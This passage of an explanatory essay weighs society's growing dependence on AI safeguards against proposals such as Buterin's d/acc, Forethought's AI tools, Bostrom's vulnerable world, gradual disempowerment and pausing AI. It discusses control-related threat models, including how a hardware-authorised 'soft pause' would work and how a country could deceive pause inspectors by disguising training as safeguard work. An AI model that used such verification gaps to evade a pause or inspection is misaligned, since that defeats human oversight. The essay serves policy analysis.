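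If every AI in Buterin's story failed, the filters and masks would still work. He did not write the story as an answer to the dependence objection, but it is a good one, because AI adds to a defence that people could run without it. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risks of relying too much on AI more directly.

But decentralisation removes fewer dependences than it seems to. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that a small group can use a solar panel but only a large one can manufacture it, so technology that looks independent may have a bottleneck in its supply chain. Similarly, a million people running their own AI assistants are safe from a supplier withdrawing its service, but if all the assistants are copies of one model, they share its mistakes.

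The economist Glen Weyl objects to the term itself. He told Big Think that he does not find the word "defensive" coherent, because it leaves open who is defending against what. A government could call mass surveillance defensive. Buterin's insistence on decentralised and democratic technology rules out some of these uses, but people would still have to argue over each case.

#### Choosing which AI tools come first

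*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the same idea to AI itself. It recommends speeding up tools that help people foresee dangers, such as AI forecasters, and tools that help rivals reach agreements. It also recommends tools for particular risks, including automated AI safety research and systems that monitor for new pathogens. Supporters could prepare training data for these tools, write tests to measure their progress, or persuade AI companies to give them computing power.

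Forethought accepts that some of these efforts would bring a tool forward by only weeks or months. It argues that this could still be valuable when AI is improving quickly, because even a short head start might mean that a defence arrives before the threat it counters. It suggests that about 30% of the people who work on existential risk should make such tools a focus now.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue for speeding up useful applications rather than slowing down dangerous tools. They say that almost everyone will support a useful application, whereas delaying a technology creates opponents. Like Yudkowsky, they add that one group can speed something up by itself. They acknowledge that some useful tools would accelerate AI in general, and count that as a drawback.

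A group that can introduce a safeguard without anyone's agreement can also create a dependence that no one knows about. They do not discuss this drawback of the freedom to act alone.

The dependence objection applies very unevenly to these proposals.

| Proposal | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|
| Air filters, and vaccines that many clinics can make (Buterin) | Hardly at all, because they work without AI |
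| AI research on making AI safe (Forethought) | Little if people can understand and use the results; a great deal if only another AI can |
| AI monitoring for new pathogens (Forethought) | Strongly, unless laboratories keep another way to look |
| AI forecasts for leaders (Forethought) | Strongly, if leaders stop forming their own judgements |
| AI that enforces treaties (Forethought) | Most strongly, because enforcement works only if the parties cannot easily switch it off |

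Even where the objection is strong, it may not be a reason to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat adds 2 percentage points a year to the chance of catastrophe until a defence arrives, and that hurrying brings the defence forward by six months. Hurrying then removes about 1 percentage point of risk. If hurrying also means leaving out a fallback, and its absence adds 0.1 percentage points a year, the added risk takes ten years to cancel the reduction. It is then sensible to introduce the defence quickly and build the fallback well within those ten years. The history of satellite timing suggests that people tend to put off building the fallback.

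Forethought worries more about misuse. It warns that coordination tools could help a small clique hold on to power, or let people commit themselves before they are wise enough to choose well. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* therefore supports only carefully chosen coordination tools. An irreversible commitment resembles dependence in one respect, since the people bound by it can no longer choose the alternative.

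### The vulnerable world

How much people should rely on advanced AI also depends on where they think the danger lies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to require rare materials and a large industry, but nobody could have known beforehand that they would be too hard to make at home.

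Nick Bostrom argues that if people keep inventing technologies, they may eventually find a "black ball", one that by default destroys civilization. He argues that present institutions could not cope with it, because states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Michael Nielsen has a closely related worry about "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easy-to-follow ways to cause a catastrophe.

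One of Bostrom's possible remedies is extremely thorough policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. Buterin cites this scenario as an extreme case of central control. It would also be a safeguard in which people could not take over if the AI failed. Even if one person could watch ten streams at once, monitoring eight billion people would require 800 million watchers on every shift.

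The best objection to the vulnerable world hypothesis is that its proposed remedy could be as bad as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A government able to watch everyone might permanently ruin humanity's prospects even if no one ever discovers a technology that would devastate civilization by default. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, and Bostrom does not claim to. These points weaken the case for building a surveillance system in advance, but they would not reduce the danger if someone did discover a way to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen.

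### The fragile world

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that technology may make civilisation unsafe even if no single invention is dangerous. In his view, some kinds of complexity make a society fragile, perhaps inevitably. As useful systems come to rely on one another, ordinary failures can combine into a disaster that nobody designed and that would have been hard to predict.

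To illustrate with invented numbers, if civilisation needs 50 systems and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of failing beyond repair, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 5%. With 100 systems, it is about 10%. Each new system makes civilisation more fragile, even though it may be an improvement by itself.

The best objection is that complex societies also have more ways to recover. If each of the 100 systems has a fallback that works nine times in ten, the yearly chance falls from 10% to 1%, which is lower than it was with 50 systems and no fallbacks. Modern economies have absorbed many failures, including the Amazon cloud outage and the satellite timing error. But these failures were limited, and the engineers repairing them had electricity, telephones and food, so the recoveries are weak evidence that a society could recover from losing several of those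 at once.

In the timing model, someone who believes in the vulnerable world expects a high b, because the next discovery might be ruinous. They might therefore reasonably accept an AI safeguard that has no fallback yet. Someone who believes in the fragile world expects a high c, because an AI safeguard is one more system that everything else depends on, and they would see the missing fallback as the main danger. Someone who finds both views plausible has good reason to favour protections that work without AI, since these lower b and add little to c.

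### Gradual disempowerment

Neither of those pictures covers the possibility that the safeguards work perfectly and people still lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI or any plot by AI systems to seize power.

The argument starts from two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they cannot neglect them entirely. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

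If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions have less need for human labour. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. The firms that gain can spend money to influence politics, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might remain rich for a time while their influence shrinks, and that in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

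Institutions have also depended on people, and this is partly why people have been safe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. If they are right, it is the most important unrecognised dependence in the debate, and a fallback for each AI system would not replace the protection it gives.

They also expect human skills to decline earlier than the studies of doctors and programmers suggest. Once a job looks likely to be automated, firms stop training people for it and students stop choosing it. A laboratory could then run short of biologists before it had an AI that could replace them.

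The best objection is that people do not keep their rights only by being useful. Retired people in many countries do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes and pay their pensions. Citizens could likewise vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, so their security doesn't show what would happen in a society that needs nobody's labour. That answer seems right, but it shows only that the danger is possible. The least certain part of the argument is still the claim that people who lose economic importance would permanently lose political power.

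### AI as normal technology

All three pictures look less urgent if AI changes society slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

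"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A company called Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to use, among other signs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It therefore depended partly on doctors having noticed the illness it was supposed to detect, which its makers had overlooked.

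For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would do great damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is useful whoever is right about superintelligence. For example, a hospital that can work without its network can keep treating patients whether a criminal, an AI or a storm takes the network down.

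One criticism of resilience is that there may not be enough time to build it. In his 2025 essay, Buterin described the same objection to his own programme and found it the most compelling. AI safety researchers had told him that if superintelligence might be only about six years away, building good defences is not enough, and governments also have to slow the dangerous work. Resilience also does little against Nielsen's dominant recipes, which people could hardly defend against at all.

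Recent adoption has in places been faster than the essay suggests. Project Glasswing, for example, gave power and water suppliers an advanced model within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these organisations used it to look for software flaws and did not give it control of their pumps.

Slow adoption would not remove the problem of unrecognised dependence. Satellite timing spread over decades while competent engineers watched, and critical industries still came to rely on it without knowing. People who expect AI to be a normal technology should therefore expect similar unrecognised dependence on it, and the resilience they recommend will depend on how much effort goes into finding it.

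### When stopping becomes expensive

Many people who favour building AI quickly count on being able to stop later. Bostrom, who advises slowing down before full deployment, assumes this will be possible. Buterin proposes, as a last resort, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time.

Dependence on AI that is already in use could make such a pause much more harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers are about to launch a superintelligence with a 10% transition risk, and that a year's pause would halve that risk.

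| Choice (invented numbers) | Risk of catastrophe during the year | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | none | 90% |
| Pause, with existing AI safeguards still running | 1% | 94% |
| Pause, with safeguards off and partial fallbacks | 3% | 92% |
| Pause, with safeguards off and no fallbacks | 6% | 89% |

The last pause does more harm than good. A leader who discovered this only after ordering it would be under heavy pressure to end it early, while one who knew beforehand might never order it, leaving everyone who had relied on the pause as a precaution without that protection.

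The effect of a pause on AI safeguards depends on what it stops. A pause in training new models leaves existing ones running, so a hospital keeps the AI that guards its network, though it may gradually fall behind if attackers keep improving their tools. Buterin's soft pause would be harsher because it could stop existing models too. He suggests building industrial AI hardware that runs only if three international bodies sign a weekly authorisation, with no practical way to authorise one machine and not another. This would make it hard for armies to obtain exemptions, but withholding authorisation would stop a data centre that screens DNA orders along with one training a dangerous model. Safeguards could continue only on hardware outside the scheme, such as ordinary laptops, so anyone who supports a soft pause should want fallbacks that run on such hardware.

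Dependence would also make a pause harder to verify. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI centres are idle. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a centre is using power. But if the centre has to keep AI safeguards running, they must find out what its computers are doing, and a country could cheat by describing its training as safeguard work.

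Competition adds to the difficulty. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The model suggests that mechanisms for committing firms in advance can sometimes help. However, a promise to pause is a weak commitment if everyone can see that the firm's customers could not cope with a pause.

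#### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are consistent with this argument but barely test it. OpenAI's quarantine of its research model and its September pause seem to have affected mainly its own researchers, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models after the American order in June. In each case, somebody stopped an AI system before many people depended on it, so these events don't show whether a company would switch off a model that had protected hospitals for ten years.

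The main reply to the dependence argument against pausing AI is that early, limited pauses do little harm. Early on, people have had little time to lose their old skills, and a limited pause can leave everyday services running. An early pause also works as a drill that may expose dependences while they are still small. On this view, growing dependence is a reason to pause sooner and more often.

The strongest reason to hesitate is Bostrom's view that a pause improves safety most once the finished system exists. If he is right, pausing is easiest early on, when it improves safety least, and people may depend too heavily on AI to pause later, when it would help most.

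He also worries that a pause might never end, because people may decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives. Dependence creates the opposite problem, since people who rely on AI every day can always find a reason to delay switching it off.

Governments can ease this conflict by preparing for a late pause years in advance. They could require the most important safeguards to run on older models, which a halt to new development would not affect, and make operators show in drills that they could cope for as long as the pause might last. A country that had done this could stop its most advanced AI for six months without also turning off its defences against other dangers.
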